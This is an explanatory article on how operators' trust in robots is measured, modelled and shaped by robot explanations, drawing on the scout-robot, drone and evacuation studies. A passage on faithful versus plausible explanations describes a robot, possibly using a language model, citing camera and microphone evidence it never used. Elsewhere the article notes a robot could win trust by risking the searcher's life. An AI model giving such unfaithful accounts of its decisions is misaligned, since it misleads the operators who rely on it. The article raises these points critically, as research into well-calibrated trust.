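# Human–Robot Collaboration and Operators' Trust in AI Explanations of Robot Decisions

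## Robots, operators and well-placed trust

In human–robot collaboration, people and robots share work, and a person can follow, correct or stop the robot. The robots may be arms on an assembly line, drones, machines that search dangerous buildings, or driverless vehicles with human supervisors. An operator is anyone who supervises, directs or works beside such a robot and can override it. More and more of these robots explain what they recommend or do, often in ordinary sentences, and the operator may have only seconds to decide whether to override them.

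Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, built a simulation around one such decision. A searcher and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a camera, a microphone and a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, and then declares it safe or dangerous. The searcher decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A searcher who enters a building with a threat inside without the gear dies, and the team has to start the town again. In one version, the robot's camera is faulty and misses gunmen, so the robot sometimes declares a dangerous building safe.

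Suppose the robot reports that the doctor's office is safe and the searcher walks in without the gear. The searcher is relying on the robot. Reliance means following a robot's recommendation or leaving the robot in charge, and trust is the attitude behind it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work has borrowed, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The searcher is uncertain because they cannot see through the wall, and vulnerable because they may die if the robot is wrong.

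How much trust the robot deserves depends on its reliability, the share of its decisions that are right. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. Over-trust exceeds what the robot can do, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Their example of under-trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In the simulated town, the searcher dies as a result of over-trust and wastes about a minute per building as a result of under-trust.

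A robot's manner can produce over-trust too. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 68% of people who worked with an attentive but poorly performing robot expressed high trust in its judgment, the same share as among people whose robot performed well but paid them little attention.

Well-placed trust requires more than matching a robot's overall record. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely trust responds to differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. Specificity matters with the scout whose camera is broken, because a searcher should trust it about chemicals but doubt it about gunmen. A single level of trust can't capture that difference, even if it is accurate on average.

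Over-trust is an attitude, whereas automation bias shows in behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A searcher makes what psychologists call an error of commission if they hear shouting behind the door but still go in unprotected because the robot declared the building safe. In an error of omission, the robot fails to flag a danger and the searcher, who has stopped looking, also misses it.

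### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See took from social psychology a model in which trust is an attitude. Beliefs about the machine shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a robot but have no time to hand the task over to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, an operator with three drones in the air who can watch only one at a time has to rely on at least two of them, even without trusting them.

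Task difficulty can also raise or lower people's reliance on an automated aid, depending on which of two effects is stronger. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a harder task can make people rely on the aid more because the task looks hard to them too. It also makes the aid err more often, and if people notice the errors, they trust the aid less and so rely on it less.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured both people's trust in an automated aid and their readiness to switch to its answer. The 80 online participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants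 rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. But their readiness to switch changed with the aid's reliability, rising in the first group and falling in the second.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the two trends differed significantly from each other but neither differed significantly from zero. People could also rely more on a more reliable aid without changing their opinion of it. They probably switch answers when they are unsure about an image, and a reliable aid disagrees with them mostly on images they have misjudged.

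Still, the wider literature also suggests that trust is a poor predictor of dependence. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed published correlations between the two and concluded that the average across people was quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the link a little more favourably, as generally positive but widely varying in strength. When Wang and colleagues added explanations to their scout robot, reported trust rose, but how often people followed its recommendations did not change significantly. Designers can therefore infer rather little about what operators will do from the fact that an explanation raised trust.

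### One hundred recommendations

Even if trust and reliance rose and fell together, the right average amount of either would be a poor target. For example, suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two operators each accept 80 of them. If every decision has two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
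|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Operator B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Both operators follow an 80% reliable robot 80% of the time. If asked to rate their trust out of 100, both might answer 80, and both would look perfectly calibrated on that measure. But operator B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so B's acceptance is unrelated to whether the robot is right. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would do better than B, with 80 correct decisions.

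Unlike operator B, operator A has discrimination, the ability to accept a robot's right decisions and reject its wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures discrimination as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, *F* is the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For operator B, *H* and *F* are both 0.8, so *d′* is zero. The response bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures an operator's general readiness to accept recommendations regardless of their quality. It is negative for people who lean towards accepting, and B's is about −0.84.

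The two quantities matter separately because explanations that only persuade can look helpful. Suppose the robot begins to explain its recommendations, so convincingly that B now accepts all 100. Correct decisions rise from 68 to 80, which would count as a success in an evaluation of accuracy, but *d′* has not improved. B now accepts the 16 right recommendations that B used to reject, but also the 4 wrong ones. If these were all "safe" recommendations in the simulated town, rejecting a right one would waste a minute with the gear and accepting a wrong one would kill someone. The explanations would then have saved 16 minutes and caused four more deaths.

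Real advice-takers mostly look like neither A nor B. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. None involved a robot. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 in the formula, so people told good advice from bad somewhat better than chance, but they were reluctant to take either. The AI was right 77% of the time, and on some of the tasks people would have scored higher by accepting its answer more often. Across 16 variants of advice with explanations, drawn from four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall shift in either discrimination or bias.

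### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the oldest tool, and they do not all measure the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two that are common in robotics. On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people estimate, for example, what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. On the Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale, they respond to statements, including one about whether the robot's movement made them uneasy. Someone beside a fast, accurate but alarming robot arm could score high on the first and low on the second. A third scale, for automation in general, has 12 items, five of them about distrust. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of an aviation weather aid, reverse-scored those five and averaged all 12 into one score.

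People usually fill in such forms after the work is over, so a moment of doubt halfway through may go unrecorded. A form also cannot establish that trust is calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about, among other things, whether their trust matched their system's performance. As Rehman acknowledges, the answers measure a belief about calibration, and checking that belief would require independent data on each system's performance.

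A single question asked during the task detects changes in trust that a questionnaire at the end misses. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with automation that let them watch videos during the drive. A voice asked them eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7, while the researchers recorded how closely they monitored the road and how often they took the wheel. After a failure, monitoring dropped back as soon as the car drove normally again, but trust took longer to recover. However, a single rating cannot show what the driver distrusts, and asking for it eight times may well prompt doubts that drivers would not otherwise have had.

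The simplest behavioural measure of trust is the share of recommendations that an operator follows, but operators A and B have already shown that it can mislead. It can also make people who work with good robots look better at judging advice than they are. In the scout simulation, the robot seldom erred, so following its advice and deciding correctly were almost the same thing, with a correlation of .957. Agreeing with advice is also different from relying on it. A searcher who has looked through the window and seen an empty room would have gone in without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first decision already matches the advice.

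Most experimenters now avoid this problem by having people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. Counting how often people switch is not enough, because the count, like the share of advice followed, doesn't separate right advice from wrong. It is better to compute two rates: how often people switched when they began wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. These rates come close to measuring discrimination itself. But they fit robot work badly, because someone standing next to a moving arm seldom has time to form a first opinion, and Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first changes how people see the advice.

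When an operator gives no first decision, researchers can still count separately how much right advice and how much wrong advice the operator accepts, as in the table above. This measure bears most directly on whether an explanation helps. Researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong, which is easy in a simulation and often hard on a factory floor. They also need enough errors to count. A robot that is right 98% of the time makes two errors per hundred decisions, which is too few to predict how an operator will respond to the next one.

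### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

The scout robot at the doctor's office could use a language model to write its explanations. It might then say the building is safe because the camera shows no armed people and the microphone has picked up friendly conversation, when in fact the camera had failed and the decision came only from a clean chemical reading. This explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the decision. A searcher who believes it will think the robot has ruled out gunmen. If the robot had reported only the chemical reading, the searcher would have known what remained unchecked and could have put on the gear.

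Faithfulness and plausibility vary independently. A printout of the sensor values and thresholds behind the decision might be perfectly faithful and persuade nobody. A faithful or plausible explanation can also accompany either a right or a wrong decision, and Raees and Papangelis note that imperfect explanations can push people towards too much or too little reliance, even when the advice is sound. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that language models bring this problem into robotics because they can produce convincing explanations that don't reflect the system's internal reasoning.

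Asking operators whether they understood the robot will not reveal the difference. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed a 26-item questionnaire with 1,223 participants in three languages. It measures how transparent a robot seems, meaning whether people can read its behaviour, follow its explanations and predict what it will do next. They distinguish transparency from trust and caution that transparency can lead to over-trust. But the questionnaire records perceptions, so a clear, fluent but false account of the doctor's office could score very well.

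The case of the searcher at the door raises three questions. How does an operator's trust come to match what a robot can do, for each function and at each moment? Which explanations can a person use in the few seconds before going in? When does a convincing explanation lead an operator to accept a decision they would otherwise have refused?

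## How trust follows a robot's record

Before the searcher in the simulated town has worked with the scout robot, trust in it depends on the briefing, the robot's looks and the searcher's opinion of machines in general. After ten buildings, the searcher can also judge the robot by its record. Trust then changes with each new result, so two operators can give the same final rating even though one is regaining trust after a bad start and the other is losing it after recent errors.

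Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of how trust moves from one task to the next. They based it on three regularities from earlier experiments:

- Trust at any moment depends strongly on trust the moment before.
- Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles as a person gains experience with the same robot.

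### Two counters

The model keeps two running totals for each person, *α* for good experiences with the robot and *β* for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount, *ws*, to *α*, and each failure adds another fixed amount, *wf*, to *β*. Together the totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The curve narrows as the totals grow. Predicted trust is its mean:

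trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Four numbers therefore describe a person: the two starting totals, which represent the attitude they bring to the work, and the two gains.

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang set *ws* to 20 and *wf* to 50. Suppose a searcher with those gains starts with *α* = 100 and *β* = 50, so that trust is 0.67. If the scout gets the first building right, *α* becomes 120 and trust rises to 0.71. If the scout gets it wrong, *β* becomes 100 and trust falls to 0.50. After 100 buildings, 80 of them right, *α* is 1,700 and *β* is 1,050, and trust is 0.62. Trust settles as the record grows because each new result is a smaller share of the total. One more failure now lowers trust by only about 0.01, since it adds 50 to a total of 2,750.

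Even with these gains, a success can change trust more than a failure. A searcher with *α* = 30 and *β* = 120 has trust of 0.20. A success would raise it by 0.09, while a failure would lower it by 0.05 because there is little trust left to lose.

If the robot's reliability, *r*, stays constant, the starting totals matter less and less, and trust approaches a limit:

*r* × *ws* / (*r* × *ws* + (1 − *r*) × *wf*)

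For a robot that is right 80% of the time, this gives 16 / (16 + 10), or about 0.62. The table compares the limits for several robots.

| Reliability | Final trust if *ws* = *wf* | Final trust if *ws* = 20 and *wf* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A robot that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. The model multiplies those odds by *ws*/*wf*, here 0.4, which gives 1.6 to 1, or a final trust of 0.62. For any robot that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, final trust equals reliability only if the two gains are equal. A person with gains of 20 and 50 would need a robot that is right 91% of the time to end up with trust of 0.80.

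Under this model, more experience would not close that gap, because the trust of an operator who gives failures extra weight settles permanently below the robot's reliability. Where a wrong "safe" can kill, the searcher could demand more certainty before going in without gear, rather than overweight failures, and so keep an accurate idea of how often the robot is right.

The figure of 0.62 is only illustrative, because the gains of 20 and 50 were chosen as examples rather than fitted to data. A trust rating is also different from a probability estimate. Someone who sets a slider to 62 out of 100 may know that the robot is right four times in five.

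### How well the model predicts people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment by Yang, in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see only one task's display at a time. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

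For each participant, Guo and Yang used data from the other 38 to learn which starting totals and gains were common. They then fitted the four numbers to the participant's own ratings from the first ten trials and updated them with one more rating every ten trials. The average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang gave them only the robot's successes and failures, leaving out signals such as how often the person intervened. For most participants, the gain for failure was larger than the gain for success.

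An error of 0.072 is small, but the model was regularly updated with the person's trust ratings. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Because trust settles anyway, a much simpler forecast, that trust stays at the person's last rating, might also do well, but Guo and Yang did not compare the two.

The model also fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang grouped the participants by prediction error and average trust, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' results until it stabilized. The trust of "oscillators" rose and fell throughout. "Disbelievers" reported low trust whatever the drones did, and four of the 39 participants almost always gave very low ratings.

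*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports the same three types among 45 people who searched 100 houses with a drone. The drone recommended either entering a house directly or first sending in an armoured vehicle, which took about ten seconds. Disbelievers had expected less of automation from the start, and they were less extroverted than oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Both studies used the same model's error as a criterion for sorting people, so an "oscillator" is to some extent a person whom the model predicts badly. This makes the agreement between the studies less impressive than it looks.

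In the house search, Bhat and colleagues counted a recommendation as a success if following it turned out better than doing the opposite. By that standard, a drone that sends the vehicle into a house with a 30% chance of a gunman fails seven times in ten, even if the precaution is sensible. Reported trust tended to fall after such outcomes. The average error was larger this time, at 0.127, but the pattern suggests that people trust a robot less when its caution proves unnecessary. This is a concern for designers because a robot could then gain trust by taking more chances with the searcher's life.

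Bhat and colleagues also assumed that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, so that the drone could account for trust when choosing what to recommend. A person who behaved like this would be no better than operator B from the earlier table at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If their trust settled at 0.62 rather than 0.80, they would make 57 correct decisions out of 100, compared with B's 68.

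### When failures happen, and what kind they are

The model only adds up successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. If the scout fails in 20 of 100 buildings, the searcher who starts at 0.67 ends at 0.62 whether the failures come first or last. Trust drops to 0.09 before recovering if they all come first, and rises to 0.97 before falling if they all come last. But a scout that has just failed 20 times in a row is probably broken, and one that has since succeeded 80 times in a row has probably been repaired. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed constant ability, which is an unsafe assumption for a searcher whose scout's camera has just broken.

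The timing of a robot's failures affects how much people trust it. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants operated a robot through difficult scenarios in which its reliability dropped at different points. The drops affected their trust in the robot and how well they thought they had done. A questionnaire at the end of a run can give too much weight to the first or last minutes, so Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust while the robot was running. Early failures reduced trust more than later ones.

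The two counters reproduce part of that result. In the example above, the searcher who meets the failures first trusts the robot less for most of the mission, so average trust over the whole run is lower. But early failures have no lasting effect in the model, because both searchers finish with the same level of trust. An operator who stopped using the robot for good after a bad first hour would not fit the model at all, and would also stop collecting the evidence that might change their mind.

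Researchers have recently paid more attention to repeated failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that robots fail repeatedly in practice, whereas much earlier research looked at single failures. They examined how the type and sequence of failures, and the robot's apparent awareness of them, shape people's view of a robot they work with. The counters treat a robot that drops three parts the same as one that drops a part, fetches the wrong tool and then stops for no reason. An operator might conclude that the first robot has a bad gripper but is otherwise fine, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommended.

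Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, inferred trust from people's choices. While working on a second task, participants could either steer a delivery robot by hand or let it drive itself. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between a few unobserved states, and events such as a failed delivery change the probabilities of moving. The person's choice between steering and self-driving is evidence of their current state. Such a model allows trust to drop suddenly from one level to another, and can also include what the robot says after a failure, which in this study ranged from an explanation to a denial.

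### How much performance matters

A model of trust based only on a robot's successes and failures makes sense if trust depends mainly on performance. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled the research available at the time in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. In ten studies that reported correlations, trust had a correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, 0.11 with environmental factors such as the type of task, 0.09 with characteristics of the person, and only 0.03 with the robot's other attributes, such as personality and human likeness.

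Performance was the strongest factor, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. In controlled experiments, the effects of the robot's performance and attributes were closer in size. Performance had an effect of 0.71 standard deviations, based on only two studies, and attributes had an effect of 0.47. Hancock and colleagues warned that the small effect of personal characteristics might reflect a lack of research. Almost all the studies asked people about trust only once, after the interaction.

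Hancock and new colleagues later extended the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* and found further significant influences in all three categories (robot, person and context). According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot-related factors still carried more weight in the update than personal ones, but personal factors now mattered too. The disbelievers in the drone experiments are more consistent with this finding than with the 2011 result.

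Large differences in a robot's performance affect trust. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people worked with a robot that loosened rusty screws. Their average trust rating was 6.0 after the robot had succeeded every time and 2.69 after it had failed every time. Few operators will face such a contrast. When Desai and colleagues analysed many influences together in their 2012 study, participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Someone who steers a robot out of trouble may take credit for the recovery or blame themselves for letting the trouble happen, and a count of the robot's successes and failures doesn't capture either reaction.

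Performance is only part of what people mean by trust. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* distinguishes performance-based trust, which concerns whether a robot is capable and reliable, from relation-based trust, in which people accept it as a social agent. A robot's record of successes and failures bears directly on performance-based trust.

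### The evacuation experiment

One well-known experiment fits the two counters badly. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes how a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 participants to a conference room. For half of them, it navigated badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) explains that a hidden researcher steered the robot, which in the bad version went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit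 they had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong. With the illustrative gains of 20 and 50, one failure at the start lowers the searcher's trust from 0.67 to 0.50. If each person followed the robot with a probability of 0.50, all 13 who had watched it go wrong would follow it in about one of every 8,000 repetitions of the experiment.

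The researchers had expected people to hold the bad navigation against the robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines the risk of trusting as the size of the possible loss times the probability that the other party lets one down, and that probability should seem high for a robot that has just got lost. In online experiments, people had reacted as expected. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way through a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. In one emergency version, they had 30 seconds to get their character out alive, and the share who chose the robot again fell by 50% after a single bad performance. When only a bonus of up to a dollar was at stake, the share fell by 30%, and some people who no longer trusted the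 robot kept it because they thought any guide was better than none. In a later simulation, a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency, much as the real one did, and again far fewer people followed it.

Robinette's team then tried worse failures with the physical robot. For some participants, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Some people still followed it, and most of those sent to the dark room did not leave by the way they had come in. Of all 42 participants in the main and follow-up experiments, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World (2016). That leaves only 16 people across all the follow-up conditions, too few to tell which kind of failure makes people stop following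 the robot.

Some readers who commented on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, doubted that these participants trusted the robot. One questioned whether the psychologists had really taken themselves out of the situation, and another thought people were simply doing what they believed was expected of them. Anonymous comments carry little authority, but the objection is a good one. A student who assumes that a university would not send them into a fire can reasonably follow a robot that seems confused, because they trust the university. Wagner and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that several participants explained the danger away as part of the experiment and that others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger.

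The breakdown condition somewhat weakens the objection, because an experimenter had told participants that the robot was faulty. But participants could still have assumed that the robot's return was planned. A fairer test would add a group who found a plain arrow, or nothing, in the smoky hallway.

Other explanations do not depend on the experimenters. Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting had little to do with knowing the emergency exits. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Many participants never noticed the exit sign and looked almost only at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that if these participants saw no alternative, the situation may not have involved trust as the researchers define it. When asked afterwards,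 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred that trust from having followed it.

People also defer to robots when they don't know they are in a study. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people recognised it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Neither trust in an experimenter nor a good record on the robot's part can explain their decision.

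Unlike operators, the evacuees could not take control of the robot. They had one decision to make in the smoke, which was whether to follow the robot's directions. Participants in the 2012 study by Desai and colleagues could turn their robot's autonomy on or off throughout the run, and when its reliability dropped, they changed how often and when they did so.

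## How a robot's explanation is produced

An operator who can take over from a robot needs to know when to do so. The robot's record gives only its average performance, which is the same figure whether the robot is at a doctor's office or a cafe. An explanation can add information about the current decision, but only if its wording depends on what produced that decision. Some methods of generating explanations ensure that the two are very closely linked, while others don't ensure any link.

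### Sentences filled in from a decision model

Wang and colleagues gave their scout robot a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for acting when some of the facts are hidden. The scout can observe its own location and the searcher's, but it can't directly observe whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals. It uses its sensor readings and assumed sensor error rates to calculate a probability for each possible situation. These probabilities are called its belief. It then predicts the likely results of declaring the building safe or dangerous, scores them, and makes the declaration with the higher expected score. Searched buildings and a healthy searcher raise the score, and time spent lowers it. If the searcher's health carried little weight in the score, the robot would send people into buildings that might be dangerous in order to finish sooner.

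A POMDP has six parts, and Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each.

| Part of the model | What it holds | Content of an example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (*A*) | What the robot can do or declare | The doctor's office is safe |
| State (*S*) | The facts, including hidden ones about which the robot has only a belief | The robot is 67% confident in its assessment |
| Transition probabilities (*P*) | How likely each outcome is | Going in without gear carries a 33% chance of injury |
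| Observations (*Ω*) | The sensor readings | The sensors have found traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Observation function (*O*) | How often each sensor gives each reading | The camera software misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward (*R*) | How good or bad an outcome is | Going in without gear is dangerous, but gear costs a little time |

Programmers write the templates in advance, and the robot fills in the gaps as it works. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), gives the calculations. The stated confidence is the robot's belief that the building is safe. For the chance of injury, the robot multiplies its belief *b*(*s*) in each possible situation *s* by the chance of injury there without gear, and adds up the results. For the reward sentence, it calculates the expected reward separately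 for the searcher's survival and for speed, then chooses a favourable or unfavourable sentence for each according to the sign of the result.

The number in the sentence is therefore the same number that went into the decision, so the explanation is about as faithful to the robot's model as it can be. But the model may be wrong. If it assumes that the camera misses 5% of gunmen when the lens is covered in mud, the robot will report far too much confidence. Each template also exposes only one part of the model. A searcher who hears "safe" and "67%" doesn't learn that the model treats saving a minute as worth a one-in-three chance of a death.

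### The scout experiment

Wang and colleagues tested two of the six templates, those for confidence and sensor readings. They recruited 160 people online, paid them $10 each and analysed data from 140. Each person carried out three missions with one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right, and the other three had the faulty camera, which made them declare some dangerous buildings safe but never the reverse. About one in six of these robots' recommendations was wrong. Within each set of three, one robot gave only its recommendation, one added its confidence, and one added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. After each mission, people rated the robot's ability and how well they understood its decisions on scales from 1 to 7.

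| Robot | Explanation | Trust in ability | Felt understanding | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect | None | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
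| Perfect | Confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Perfect | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

When the robot was faulty, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except the share of recommendations followed. No difference was significant with the perfect robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people whose robot never made mistakes had no reason to examine what it told them.

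Explanations helped people tell the faulty robot's right recommendations from its wrong ones. The share of recommendations people followed rose a little, which on its own might mean that they became more compliant. But if one recommendation in six is wrong, the number of wrong recommendations people accepted can be calculated from the gap between that share and the share of correct decisions. By this calculation, people without explanations accepted about 78% of right recommendations and 57% of wrong ones. With stated confidence, they accepted about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones, and with sensor readings, about 91% and 34%. Discrimination (*d′*) rose from roughly 0.6 without explanations to 2.3 with stated confidence and 1.8 with sensor readings. These are estimates from group averages, and people who died searched some buildings again, which changes the mix of right and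 wrong advice they met. Still, the improvement is too large to be explained only by people accepting more recommendations.

### Why the stated confidence helped

A probability can help people tell a robot's right decisions from its wrong ones only if it tends to be lower for the wrong ones. The scout robot's probability tended to be lower when it was wrong because its other sensors still worked when one failed. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone often picked up something suspicious, and the robot combined the conflicting evidence into a lower probability.

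Suppose, using made-up figures, that the robot starts with a 40% estimated chance that a building holds gunmen. It assumes that its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never sees gunmen who aren't there. It also assumes that its microphone picks up hostile talk in 70% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of buildings without. The camera shows nobody armed, so the chance that the building is safe rises from 60% to 83%. That chance then rises to 93% if the microphone picks up friendly conversation, or falls to 59% if it picks up hostile talk. The robot might declare the building safe in both cases, but a searcher who hears "59%" can put on protective gear. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have learned a rule such as ignoring any recommendation with a confidence below 75%.

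People who received the sensor readings could do the same reasoning themselves. If the camera detected no gunmen but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, they could conclude that they should put on the gear, whatever the robot recommended.

An earlier version of the sensor explanation, which Wang and colleagues describe in the companion paper, failed. It covered only the robot's chemical sensor and camera. People who worked with the faulty version of the robot completed 43% of missions, compared with 52% for those who got no explanation, and trusted it no more than that group did. The camera report accurately described the robot's evidence, but a camera that misses gunmen reports an empty room whether or not they are there, so the explanation was the same whether the robot's "safe" was right or wrong. Even a searcher who had worked out that the camera was broken could only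 respond by wearing protective gear everywhere. Adding the microphone supplied evidence that changed when the robot was wrong.

The companion paper also contains reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. The two papers report almost identical averages for the conditions they share, so they evidently draw on the same participants, and neither replicates the other. The researchers ran the groups without explanations first and added the confidence and three-sensor groups only after the two-sensor explanation had produced disappointing results, so the groups they compared were recruited at different times. Everyone excluded from the companion paper for incomplete data came from a group with explanations. If careless participants dropped out of those groups but stayed in the others, that difference would account for some of the improvement.

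*Is It My Looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 61 students at a US military school each carried out eight missions with a robot, some with explanations and some without. Each mission had 15 buildings and a ten-minute limit, and the robot was wrong about three of the buildings. It stated its confidence on half the missions.

| | No explanation | Stated confidence |
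|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Trust in ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the students followed 78.9% of the advice of a robot that was right 80% of the time. That match alone is weak evidence, as operator B showed. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence. The same arithmetic implies that students without explanations accepted practically all the wrong recommendations and about 87% of the right ones, so they were more likely to accept wrong advice than right advice. When the robot stated its confidence, students accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations and 90% of the right ones.

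In this version, an injury added three minutes and putting on the gear took 40 seconds, so a student who only wanted to save time should have gone in unprotected when the chance of danger was below 40/180, or 22%. A student told only "safe" could not apply this threshold, but one who was also told the robot's confidence could skip the gear when that confidence was above 78% and wear it when it was below.

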